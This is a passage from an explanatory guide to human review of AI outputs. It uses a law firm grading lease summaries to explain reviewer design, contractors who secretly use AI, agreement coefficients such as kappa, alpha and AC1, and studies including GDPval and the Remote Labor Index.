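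But if one solicitor marks more harshly than the others, the summaries that only this person reads will look worse than they are. The six shared summaries can reveal the harshness but may be too few to measure it well. Without any shared outputs, the customer can't measure it at all. Dev and colleagues gave each of their three essay graders a different set of 47 essays, so it's impossible to tell from the scores how far the graders would have agreed on the same essay.

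Dividing the summaries among the solicitors also weakens the gate on invented terms. If each solicitor independently catches 60% of invented terms, one reader misses 40% of them, while three readers together miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%. The firm might therefore divide the work on C1 to C4 but have all three solicitors check every summary for C5.

Whatever the design, a computer should assign the summaries at random and give each solicitor a different random order, so that the same few summaries aren't always read last, when the solicitors are tired. The firm should also remove anything that reveals which system wrote each summary, such as a logo or standard opening line. Lepine and colleagues similarly removed identifying details from the valuation reports before the experts graded them. The solicitors should work alone until they have recorded their verdicts, as the two tutors did.

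### Experts and non-experts

In 2008 Snow and colleagues showed that the combined judgements of several non-experts could match expert quality on a range of language tasks. This result helped make crowd work a standard way of collecting data, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026). The tasks in the 2008 study were much simpler than judging a lease summary, and more recent comparisons are less favourable to crowd workers.

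*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers and AI models with the original human coders from 14 published studies, who had sorted texts into categories. The researchers recruited 165 people in the United States and assigned each a coding task from one of the studies. Each person coded 20 texts, ten on which AI models agreed most and ten on which they agreed least. The crowd workers disagreed more with one another on the ambiguous texts. But they also agreed less with the original coders than the AI models did, both on tasks that the original coders had found easy to agree on and on harder ones, so ambiguity alone can't explain the gap. The original coders may have had more training, more knowledge and more interest in the project, and the result doesn't show which of these the crowd workers lacked.

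The RAND pilot by Dev and colleagues is closer to rubric scoring of AI outputs. Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded an AI model's answers to 48 specialised biology questions. Each question had a list of 1 to 22 points that an answer should contain, and the graders marked each point as present or absent. Three biologists with doctorates had already graded the same answers. In the pilot's essay task, three administrative assistants scored essays from 1 to 6, and the researchers compared their scores with those of experienced essay graders.

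The non-experts' scores differed from the expert score by an average of 0.187 of the scale in biology and 0.159 for the essays, or about 0.8 of a point out of 6. These errors seem modest for people who knew so little biology. The rubric is probably much of the reason, because a grader who doesn't know which steps an experiment needs can still check whether an answer includes the steps on a list.

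However, we can't tell from the pilot how much worse the non-experts were than experts. The expert score combined the judgements of two or three people, and any one of them would have differed from it too, but the report doesn't give the size of that difference. If a typical biologist differed by 0.15, the research assistants did almost as well, whereas a difference of 0.03 would mean they did much worse. The pilot also had only three people per task, which is too few to learn much about non-experts in general, and the researchers call it small and preliminary.

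They also compared the non-experts with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, which had smaller errors of 0.120 in biology and 0.134 for the essays. After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual graders, only the essay result was statistically significant. They recommend using autograders (AI models that apply a rubric) to replace or supplement non-experts in large evaluations. A customer considering cheap non-expert reviewers should take this recommendation seriously, particularly as the best AI models are now much stronger than GPT-4.1.

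Whether the law firm needs an expert reviewer depends on the criterion. If C1 says "States that the rent is £84,000 a year", a paralegal can judge it as well as a partner can, because the criterion includes the correct answer. C5 doesn't include one, so judging it may take more expertise. The firm can find out where expertise matters by having paralegals and solicitors mark the same ten trial summaries and comparing their verdicts on each criterion. It can then avoid paying partners for verdicts that paralegals give just as accurately.

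### Reviewers who use AI

A reviewer who works at home and earns a fixed amount per task has a reason to let an AI model do the work. Cox (September 2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. Some of the projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, and one contractor said people used AI "all the time". Mercor, a company that supplies such workers, told Cox that its contracts forbid using AI this way and that it removes anyone it catches. According to Futurism, Mercor also makes contractors install time-tracking software. Futurism cited a Wall Street Journal report that some contractors had used AI to rate AI outputs.

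These reports don't show how common the practice is, and the published figures mostly concern written answers. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of 100 who had collected written responses from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience of such studies, so less experienced researchers may have missed some. For the share of workers who use AI, Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using it for open-ended questions, and a 2023 estimate of 30% to 40% of crowd workers.

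The rate for verdicts could be lower because marking a criterion "met" takes less effort than writing a paragraph, or higher when the reviewer must first read a sixty-page lease.

When a reviewer submits an AI model's verdict, the customer thinks it comes from a person, even though the verdict may well be correct. If three solicitors all paste the summary into the same model, the firm gets one opinion three times and mistakes it for agreement. If it then uses their verdicts to test an autograder, it is comparing one AI with another. A customer who is happy with AI verdicts can also get them directly from a model for far less money. RAND estimated that grading 47 essays cost $300 with a non-expert and about 19 cents with GPT-4.1.

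Reviewers who use AI are hard to catch. In the survey, researchers who had noticed it most often mentioned an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, but reviewers who only tick boxes leave no writing to judge. The firm could ask for a short reason with each verdict, although an AI can write that too. An internal guide that Cox obtained tells supervisors not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and to judge a worker's overall pattern instead of a single clue. Forbidding AI may not help much either, since Velutharambath and colleagues point out that a warning can give people the idea of using it.

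The RAND pilot shows how easily a customer can leave the rules on outside tools unclear. According to the report's main text, the instructions discouraged graders from using outside resources such as web searches, but according to an appendix, the researchers neither encouraged nor discouraged internet or AI tools. A law firm could instead let its solicitors use AI to search a lease, provided they read the clause it finds and record the clause number. If the firm wants verdicts without any AI, it should probably have the solicitors work in person and on paper.

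### Keeping the reviewers who agree

Another contractor told Cox that they rated outputs at random or deliberately chose the worst one. A reviewer like this would disagree with almost everyone, so a customer could try to screen reviewers by agreement, keeping those who match the others and dropping those who don't. The customer doesn't need to know the correct verdicts to do this.

In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired 36 people with backgrounds in writing to score AI-generated texts from 1 to 5. Two people scored each text, and the researchers averaged their scores, partly to preserve the diversity of human judgement. For the data that the researchers planned to publish, the five people who had agreed most with the others re-checked all the annotations.

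There is a good argument for trusting such people. Suppose that reviewers make their mistakes independently, that one reviewer is right with probability p and that a colleague is right with probability q. On a met-or-not-met criterion they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

probability of agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the colleague is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time agrees with them on 74% of verdicts. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time agrees on 56%, and one who guesses agrees on 50%. As long as the colleagues do better than chance, more accurate reviewers agree with them more often, so the firm can rank its solicitors without knowing the correct answers.

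The argument fails when reviewers make the same mistakes, and an invented lease term is an error that many readers will miss. Suppose three of the thirty summaries contain an invented term so plausible that Reviewers A and B miss it every time, while Reviewer C catches all three and raises no false alarms. On C5, A and B agree on all thirty summaries, and C agrees with each of them on 27, or 90%. C has the lowest agreement even though C is the only reviewer who made no mistakes.

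Whether the firm would remove C after the original summary depends on whether it compares total scores or individual verdicts. The totals were 11, 12 and 2, so C looks like the outlier. When each solicitor's five verdicts are compared with those of the two colleagues, A and C each match in four of the ten comparisons and B matches in six, so C stands out no more than A. A firm that looked only at the totals would drop C. The average score would then rise from 8.3 to 11.5 out of 14, and the remaining solicitors would agree on C5. If the invented term was in the summary, dropping C would make the evaluation worse while making it appear more reliable.

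Check items can still have this problem. If the firm chooses them from summaries everyone agreed on, as in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, they will never include an invention that only C noticed. Planted errors are better because the firm knows they are there even if every solicitor misses them.

The practice is easier to defend in *RAVEL*, where the reviewers scored the quality of writing and often no fact could settle a disagreement. But the five people who agreed most with the others may have had the most conventional taste. If they changed many of the unusual scores, they removed some of the diversity that the averaging was supposed to preserve.

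Low agreement is a good reason to check a reviewer's verdicts, but not to delete them. On C5, the firm can ask C to point to the term in the summary and then search the lease for it, which should take a few minutes. Matters of judgement are harder to settle this way. If the baker is the only reviewer who finds a summary confusing, he may have read it carelessly, or he may be the only person on the panel who reads it as a client would.

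## Agreement between reviewers and how it is measured

To tell whether a solicitor's agreement with colleagues is unusually low, the firm first has to measure agreement. The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of comparisons in which two reviewers give the same verdict. Three reviewers form three pairs, so each criterion in the lease rubric gives three comparisons:

| Criterion | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Pairs that agree |
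|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | met | met | met | 3 of 3 |
| C2 | met | met | not met | 1 of 3 |
| C3 | not met | met | met | 1 of 3 |
| C4 | met | not met | not met | 1 of 3 |
| C5 | not met | not met | met | 1 of 3 |
| **Total** | | | | **7 of 15** |

Raw agreement is 7/15, or about 47%, which is close to the minimum of 5/15. Agreement can't fall below that because, with only two possible verdicts, at least two of the three reviewers must agree on each item.

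Some raw agreement is due to chance. Two solicitors who tossed coins instead of reading the summary would agree about half the time. If both knew that the assistant was usually right and each marked a random 95% of summaries "met", they would agree 90.5% of the time.

### Correcting for chance

Most agreement coefficients remove this luck with the same formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

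An agreement coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, explains that the coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement.

*Cohen's kappa*, from 1960, is for two reviewers. If the first marks a share *a* of items as met and the second a share *b*, then

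chance agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Reviewers A and B each marked three of the five criteria as met, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. They agreed on three of the five, which gives a kappa of (0.60 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.17. Kappa is also 0.17 for reviewers B and C, but it is −0.67 for reviewers A and C, who agreed only on C1.

*Fleiss' kappa*, from 1971, extends the idea to larger panels. Observed agreement is the share of agreeing pairs, averaged over all the items. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each verdict across the whole panel. The three solicitors gave 15 verdicts, of which nine were "met", so

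Fleiss' kappa = (7/15 − (0.6² + 0.4²)) / (1 − (0.6² + 0.4²)) = (0.467 − 0.52) / 0.48 ≈ −0.11

The solicitors agreed slightly less than they would have if their verdicts had been shuffled at random. Fifteen verdicts are far too few to conclude that the solicitors were guessing, which is one reason James recommends publishing a confidence interval with any agreement coefficient.

*Krippendorff's alpha* works from disagreement instead:

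alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

In the lease table, observed disagreement is 8/15, or 0.533. Chance disagreement is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from the fifteen, without replacement, do not match. This is (2 × 9 × 6) / (15 × 14), or 0.514, so alpha is about −0.04. It differs from the Fleiss' kappa of −0.11 only because the table is so small. With hundreds of verdicts, the two coefficients are almost equal. Alpha's practical advantage is that it allows for missing verdicts. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of reviewers for every output, so the firm could not use it if all three solicitors read six summaries but only two read each of the rest.

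Pooling different criteria into one coefficient can also make the result depend on how the criteria are worded. If the firm rewords C5 as "states no term that is not in the lease", every solicitor's C5 verdict flips, though nobody's opinion changes. Raw agreement is still 7/15, but ten of the fifteen verdicts are now "met", so chance agreement rises to 0.556 and Fleiss' kappa drops from −0.11 to −0.20. The firm can avoid this by calculating a separate coefficient for each criterion across all thirty summaries, because swapping the two labels doesn't change the coefficient for a single criterion.

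### When nearly every output passes

Suppose two solicitors judge 100 summaries on one criterion. The first row below is for an assistant that fails about half the time, and the second is for a much better one. The last column gives a coefficient called Gwet's AC1.

| | Both "met" | Only first "met" | Only second "met" | Both "not met" | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
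| Weaker assistant | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Better assistant | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

The solicitors agree on 90 summaries in both rows. In the second row, each marks 95% as met, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. This is slightly higher than their actual agreement, so kappa is just below zero. Statisticians call this the *prevalence problem* or the kappa paradox. It is common in evaluations of AI systems because a good system meets most of its criteria.

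If one reviewer gives the same verdict every time, kappa is zero no matter how often the other reviewer agrees, because observed and chance agreement are equal. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked samples of an AI pipeline's work and found most of it correct. On some subsets, one annotator gave the common answer every time, so kappa was 0.000.

Kilem Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. If *q* is the average share of "met" verdicts, then

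chance agreement = 2q(1 − q)

For the better assistant, chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / 0.905 = 0.89. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 instead of kappa because AI models sorting research papers reject most of them.

However, the solicitors in the second row each failed five summaries and never the same one. If the criterion concerns a fact, one of the two was wrong about each of those ten summaries. A firm looking for faults would much rather have the solicitors in the first row, who agreed on 45 failures, yet AC1 is higher for the second. Here a kappa near zero is a fair warning, because the firm can't use one solicitor's "not met" to predict the other's score. James also notes that researchers use AC1 less often and that its results depend on choices the analyst makes. The study of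 paper screening supplements AC1 with a separate count of the relevant papers that a model wrongly rejects, because a reader is unlikely to find those again.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports both coefficients for a question about completeness, to which its annotators answered "yes" only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. These figures imply that two annotators gave the same answer about 88% of the time. When one said "no", another agreed about 93% of the time, but when one said "yes", another agreed only about 48% of the time. Those last two percentages are more useful to a customer than either coefficient, and the firm can provide them by publishing the four counts for each pair of solicitors and each criterion.

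### Scores with more than two levels

If the firm gives C2 three levels, worth 0, 2 and 4 points, a 4 and a 2 from two solicitors are a smaller disagreement than a 4 and a 0. Ordinary kappa treats both as simple mismatches. *Weighted kappa*, which Cohen added in 1968, gives partial credit for near misses:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed distance / average distance expected by chance)

Linear weights set the distance to the number of levels between the two scores, while quadratic weights square that number. Under quadratic weights, a gap of two levels therefore counts four times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha can also use graded distances.

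Giving partial credit for near misses does not remove the prevalence problem. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of AI systems on grammar and translation, three AI graders gave the same score on a five-point scale only 59% of the time and scores within one point of each other 92% of the time, yet their alpha was 0.82. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated the form of summaries of court judgments. Their ratings were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but their weighted kappa was −0.11. *M-GATE* used work from every part of the scale, while the legal annotators gave almost everything the same rating. A customer can therefore raise the coefficient by including more bad work in the sample, even if the reviewers are no more careful than before.

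For total scores, such as the lease rubric's points out of 14, analysts usually use the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs:

ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance between reviewers + remaining variance)

Suppose one solicitor gives five summaries 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 points and another gives them 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. Their ordinary correlation is 1, but the ICC is 10 / (10 + 2) = 0.83 because the second solicitor always marks 2 points lower. A version of the ICC that leaves out the variance between reviewers gives 1 and suits a firm that only wants to rank the summaries. Nagl (2026) points out in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* that a steady difference between graders does not harm a ranking but can decide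 whether somebody passes.

An ICC can also describe either one reviewer's scores or the average of a panel. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.571, but the ICC for the panel's average grade was 0.802. Both figures come from the same data, so a vendor can make reliability look higher by quoting only the second.

### The usual thresholds

Researchers often attach a word to a kappa, such as "moderate" or "substantial". *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives the usual list, from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch:

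| Label | Kappa |
|---|---|
| almost perfect | above 0.8 |
| substantial | above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| moderate | above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| fair | above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| slight | from 0 to 0.2 |
| poor | negative |

Landis and Koch admitted that their divisions were arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. They did not derive the divisions from any study of how much agreement a decision needs. Others have since chosen different pass marks. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes values above 0.67 as acceptable for drawing conclusions, while *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) calls 0.60 an industry standard. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide for programmers, tells readers to revise a rubric until kappa reaches 0.61 but gives no source for the number.

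Even with better evidence, a fixed pass mark would be hard to justify. Two solicitors who independently judge a criterion correctly 90% of the time, whether the summary is good or bad, will agree on 82% of summaries. If half the summaries are bad, their kappa is 0.64 ("substantial"). If only 5% are bad, they still agree on 82%, but their kappa falls to 0.25 ("fair"), while AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76. The solicitors are equally accurate in both cases, but under Chrome's rule the firm would rewrite its rubric in one of them.

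The firm could set its own standard for agreement based on how much harm a disagreement could cause. A kappa of 0.5 may be good enough for comparing two assistants over hundreds of summaries, but it would be worrying for C5 if missing one invented detail can put a client in court.

### How often professionals agree about AI work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected some of the most expensive human judgements of AI work so far. It compared AI systems with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and property. The experts needed at least four years' experience, and averaged 14. They also needed a record of recognition and promotion, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. OpenAI then recruited more people from the same occupations to do the grading.

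A grader received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces and wrote a detailed justification. One comparison took over an hour on average, whereas the lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues took under two minutes. For the main results, each AI model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three different people graded each attempt against the human professional's work. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

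The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes named itself. Graders who recognised a model could have let their opinion of it affect their rankings. If many graders shared that opinion, they would also have agreed more often.

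To measure agreement, the researchers scored each grader's choice as 1 if the AI's work was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's was better. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

A pair of graders scores 1 if they make the same choice, 0.5 if only one of them sees a tie, and 0 if they prefer opposite sides. Agreement averaged 70.8% between human graders and 65.7% between human graders and an autograder based on OpenAI's GPT-5. These averages include half-credit, so they are not the percentage of cases in which graders made the same choice.

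The researchers did not correct for chance, saying that Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are "less directly applicable" because their graders gave ordinal (ordered) scores. This is not a good reason, because their formula is already the observed agreement in a linearly weighted kappa. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses that coefficient for ordered scores from two human annotators, and *M-GATE* uses the ordinal form of alpha for three graders. Alpha would also have allowed for different people grading different tasks.

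A rough correction is possible. If graders choose at random but keep the overall shares of wins, ties and losses for the AI, then

chance agreement = 1 − 2 × wins × losses − ties × (1 − ties)

The four OpenAI models in the study won between 12.5% and 39.0% of their comparisons, or about 29% on average. The share of ties is an assumption here, but it makes little difference:

| Assumed wins / ties / losses | Chance agreement | Corrected agreement between humans |
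|---|---|---|
| 30% / 0% / 70% | 58% | 0.30 |
| 30% / 10% / 60% | 55% | 0.35 |
| 30% / 20% / 50% | 54% | 0.37 |

Agreement of 70.8% between people is probably about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With 10% ties, and assuming that the autograder's choices have the same distribution, its 65.7% is about 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chance alone accounts for about 55 points of both figures, so the five-point gap between people and the autograder is larger than it looks.

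Chance also helps to explain why graders agreed most about the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues say that people can more easily tell these models' work from a human's and seldom prefer it. The first reason describes real agreement, but the second raises agreement by chance, which is the prevalence problem again. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, while GPT-5 won 39.0%. If 10% of each model's comparisons were ties, graders choosing at random in those proportions would agree 72% of the time on GPT-4o and 51% on GPT-5.

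A separate check also suggests that agreement between reviewers is modest. Other experts reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human, and in 23% of their ratings they judged GPT-5's work to be better.

### Research reports and legal work

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 reviewers with at least a master's degree compare pairs of long AI-written reports. At least three reviewers judged each of the 5,651 pairs, and they could not declare a tie. Two reviewers chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.428.

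The raw figure is almost the same as in *GDPval*, but the corrected one is higher because chance agreement is only 50% when readers must pick one of two equally popular sides. Agreement also varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If both sides of each pair were equally popular within every subject, these kappas would correspond to raw agreement of about 75% for law and 67% for the arts. Lv and colleagues suggest that claims about law are easier to verify, in which case taste would account for more of the disagreement about the arts.

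Their procedure both lowered and raised agreement. They kept only the two best reports for each question, which made the choice harder. They also admitted only readers who matched the researchers' own choices on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs, and later paused anyone who fell below 80% on hidden check pairs. The guidelines told readers to put relevance to the question ahead of usefulness, completeness and coherence when these conflicted. Readers without this screening and guidance would probably agree less.

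Law is not always a subject on which people agree. Nagl's survey, from October 2026, collects figures from many studies of legal grading, including these:

| What people graded | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| US law-school essays, 17 professors without a scoring guide (1968) | ICC, one grader | 0.58 |
| German case solutions, three reviewers | ICC, one grader | 0.63 |
| AI answers to Swiss law exams, three experts | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.49 |
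| German public-law scripts, instructor and assistants | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.91 |
| Thai bar-exam essays, three examiners | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.36 |
| AI answers to US legal research questions, attorneys | Cohen's kappa | 0.64 |
| AI-written legal work in the study by Yang and colleagues | Inter-rater reliability | 0.44 |

The values in the table range from 0.36 to 0.91, but they do not form a ranking because the coefficients and the mix of good and bad answers differ. The Thai examiners' alpha rose to 0.75 where the grading rules were explicit. Detailed factual criteria also produced 99.8% raw agreement in *MKA*. The professors in the 1968 study had no such rules, but the average of all 17 grades had a reliability of 0.96.

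The gap between reviewers' marks is easier to picture than an agreement coefficient. In one German study in Nagl's survey, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 practice exam scripts on an 18-point scale, using a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. In another study, the gap was 5.25 points among people without a point scheme and 2.94 among people with one.

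### Is human agreement a ceiling for an autograder?

Many people assume that an autograder cannot agree with humans more than humans agree with each other. The Chrome guide, which calls an autograder a "judge", says, "Your judge cannot be more aligned than the humans who built it." Lv and colleagues call their 71.4% a "practical upper bound" for models trained on their readers' choices, and conclude that their own model, at 65.68%, has closed most of the gap.

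A grader who is always right can agree with each of two reviewers more often than the reviewers agree with each other. Suppose two solicitors are each right 85% of the time on a met-or-not-met criterion, and their errors are independent. They agree (both right or both wrong) 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. The perfect grader agrees with either solicitor 85% of the time, because only that solicitor's errors can cause a disagreement.

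Independence carries this argument. If the solicitors tend to overlook the same things, they agree more often, but the perfect grader gains nothing:

| Share of one solicitor's errors that the other also makes | The two solicitors agree | A perfect grader agrees with either |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 85% |
| 15% (independent errors) | 74.5% | 85% |
| 50% | 85% | 85% |
| 100% | 100% | 85% |

If the two solicitors are equally accurate, the break-even point is 50%, however accurate they are. When they share more than half of their errors, they agree with each other more often than a perfect grader could agree with either of them. An autograder that had learned to miss the same invented lease terms as the solicitors would then get a higher agreement score than one that found them all.

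The argument still holds without a correct answer if the autograder only has to predict what people will say. Suppose 70% of readers would prefer one of two reports purely as a matter of taste. Two readers picked at random agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, but an autograder that always picks the popular report agrees with 70% of readers. James cites Richie and colleagues (2022), who also warn against treating human agreement as a hard limit.

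Treating agreement between reviewers as the upper limit on an autograder's score is a bigger mistake when the autograder is trying to match a majority vote, as it was for Lv and colleagues. If their readers made independent errors at equal rates, agreement of 71.4% would mean that each was right about 83% of the time. The majority of three would then be right about 92% of the time, so a perfect autograder would score about 92%, and 65.68% would be about 26 points short. The true limit is probably lower than 92%, since some pairs of reports are hard for everyone, but the data don't show that it is 71.4%.

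The same mismatch can flatter an autograder. For Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, three attorneys and three AI models each gave verdicts on 341 rubric items. Pairs of attorneys agreed 83.4% of the time, while the models agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict 86.5% to 87.4% of the time. The researchers report that all three models exceeded the human baseline. (Their main text describes the 83.4% as agreement with the majority, but their table of results describes it as agreement between pairs.)

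Agreement with a majority is easier because voting removes some individual errors. If pairs agreed 83.4% of the time, an average attorney must have agreed with the majority about 92% of the time. Comparing a model with that figure favours the attorneys unfairly, since each of them helped to form the majority. A fair test would measure how often a model agrees with one attorney. Based on the published figures, that rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 87% for the best model, so the model could be worse or better than a typical attorney. When Drozdov and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it met every criterion, the order reversed, and the model they chose as their autograder agreed with the majority on 86.7% of answers, compared with 87.9% for the attorneys.

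Reviewers' errors are unlikely to be fully independent because some outputs are harder to judge than others. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each of a set of conversation replies. An autograder making a two-way judgement matched the most common label 93% of the time when all five people agreed, but only 75.5% of the time when at most two had chosen that label. The same replies may have been hard for both the people and the autograder, or the most common label may have been less reliable when so few people chose it.

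Measured agreement also depends on who is on the panel. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one autograder with two groups who had scored the same 1,600 summaries. Its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowd workers. A much larger autograder did not close this gap. The crowd workers' combined scores were reliable, so they were not answering at random and seem to have been judging something else. The experts predicted the crowd workers' scores no better than the autograder did.

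The law firm can find out how many errors its solicitors have in common by planting faults in some summaries. Suppose it plants 20, and Reviewers A and B each miss four. If they missed only one fault in common, an accurate autograder could agree with each of them more than they agree with each other. If they missed three in common, their agreement comes partly from missing the same faults, and the firm shouldn't use it as a target for the autograder.

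## How a panel reaches consensus

Agreement coefficients measure how much reviewers disagree, but the firm still needs a verdict. On C5 (states a term that is not in the lease), Reviewers A and B marked "not met" and Reviewer C marked "met". The score changes by six points depending on who is right, and if C5 is a gate, the whole result depends on it. Suppose Reviewer C is right because the summary tells the tenant that it can renew the lease for five years, but clause 31 rules out any renewal.

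*Agreement* on C5 is low, since only one of the three pairs of solicitors gave matching verdicts. The *majority* verdict is "not met". A *compromise* would be a result that no solicitor gave, such as deducting 2 points instead of 6. The *consensus* is the panel's final verdict, which depends on the firm's procedure. The *truth* depends on what clause 31 says and is unaffected by the panel's verdict.

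Published "consensus" scores often don't reflect consensus in the everyday sense of everybody coming to accept the result. *MedSkillAudit* (2026), a test of instruction packages for medical AI agents, calculated its "expert consensus" score by averaging two experts' marks. One package contained no working code, and the first expert gave it no mark because it failed every condition that could veto a package. Its consensus score was therefore the other expert's mark of 59.6.

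Suppose a solicitor needs 30 minutes to check a summary against its lease. The firm could settle C5 in any of these ways:

| Procedure | What reviewers learn from one another | Working time | Result on C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | Nothing | 90 minutes | Not met |
| Third reviewer only on a split | Nothing, or that a split exists | 60 or 90 minutes | Not met |
| Senior adjudicator | Nothing, but the senior may see their verdicts and reasons | 90 minutes, plus 10 to 30 for the senior | Met, if the senior checks clause 31 |
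| Open discussion | Verdicts, reasons and who holds them | 90 minutes, plus 30 for a ten-minute meeting of three | Met, if C speaks up and the others look |
| Anonymous rounds | Verdicts and reasons, without names | 90 minutes, plus about 30 spread over several days | Met, if the others look |
| Calibration meeting | Verdicts, reasons and who holds them | 90 minutes, plus 180 for a one-hour meeting of three, plus new verdicts | None until the panel marks the summary again |

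### Voting

A vote keeps the verdicts independent and requires no work beyond the original readings. But it leaves C's finding out of the final record, which shows "not met", just as it would if all three solicitors had found nothing wrong.

Majority voting works well against one person's slip, such as a solicitor misreading a date. It works badly for faults that most people overlook. Suppose, as before, that each solicitor independently catches 60% of invented terms, and also wrongly reports one in 5% of clean summaries:

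| Solicitors needed to fail a summary | Invented terms caught | Clean summaries wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three | 65% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 14% |

The firm can get most of the benefit of both rules by checking the lease after even a single report. It would then catch 94% of invented terms and clear most of the false alarms. Each report would take a few minutes to check.

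*MoveBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI fitness coaching, uses the stricter rule: an answer with dangerous advice gets zero only if at least two of the three AI graders flag the danger. A risk that only the most careful grader notices therefore doesn't change the score.

A vote takes fewer readings if the panel starts with two reviewers and calls in a third only when they disagree. The result is always the same as a vote among the same three people, because the third can't outvote two who agree. If pairs of solicitors agree 75% of the time, the firm needs an average of 2.25 readings per summary instead of 3.

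This saving can hide a disagreement on C5. If A and B read first, they agree, and C never sees the summary. If C is one of the first two, the remaining solicitor is brought in and votes against C. The verdict is the same either way, but in the second case the firm has a record of the split and can look into it.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) used a majority vote to judge much larger pieces of work. AI systems attempted 240 freelance projects, including animations and architectural plans. Three graders independently judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the original professional's work. They each made one holistic judgement because, in early trials, detailed rubrics often failed to show whether a project was really complete, particularly in design. Each judgement took 11.4 minutes on average, or about 34 minutes for a panel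 of three.

The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was expected by chance because almost all the work failed. Even the best AI system passed on only 2.5% of projects. The paper doesn't give the breakdown needed to correct exactly for chance, but suppose that two graders both passed 2% of the work and that the 5.6% they disagreed on was split evenly, with each passing another 2.8% alone. Chance agreement would then be about 91%, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.39. When one grader passed a piece of work, the other would have agreed only about 42% of the time.

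A few mistaken passes could therefore have changed the results a lot, and the researchers audited every pass themselves. Two of them also graded one AI result from each of 50 randomly chosen projects and found no good work that the graders had rejected. But a sample of 50 is small enough to be consistent with wrong rejections in up to 5.8% of cases, more than twice the best system's score.

The graders also compared pairs of AI results, and could choose either one or a tie. They made the same choice 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. They preferred opposite results only 5.9% of the time, so in most disagreements one grader chose a tie and the other preferred one of the results.

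Scores have risen since then. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the highest at the time. Human reviewers still judged the work. The researchers had built an autograder and adjusted it to match human results on earlier models, but it passed 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people passed 6.3%.

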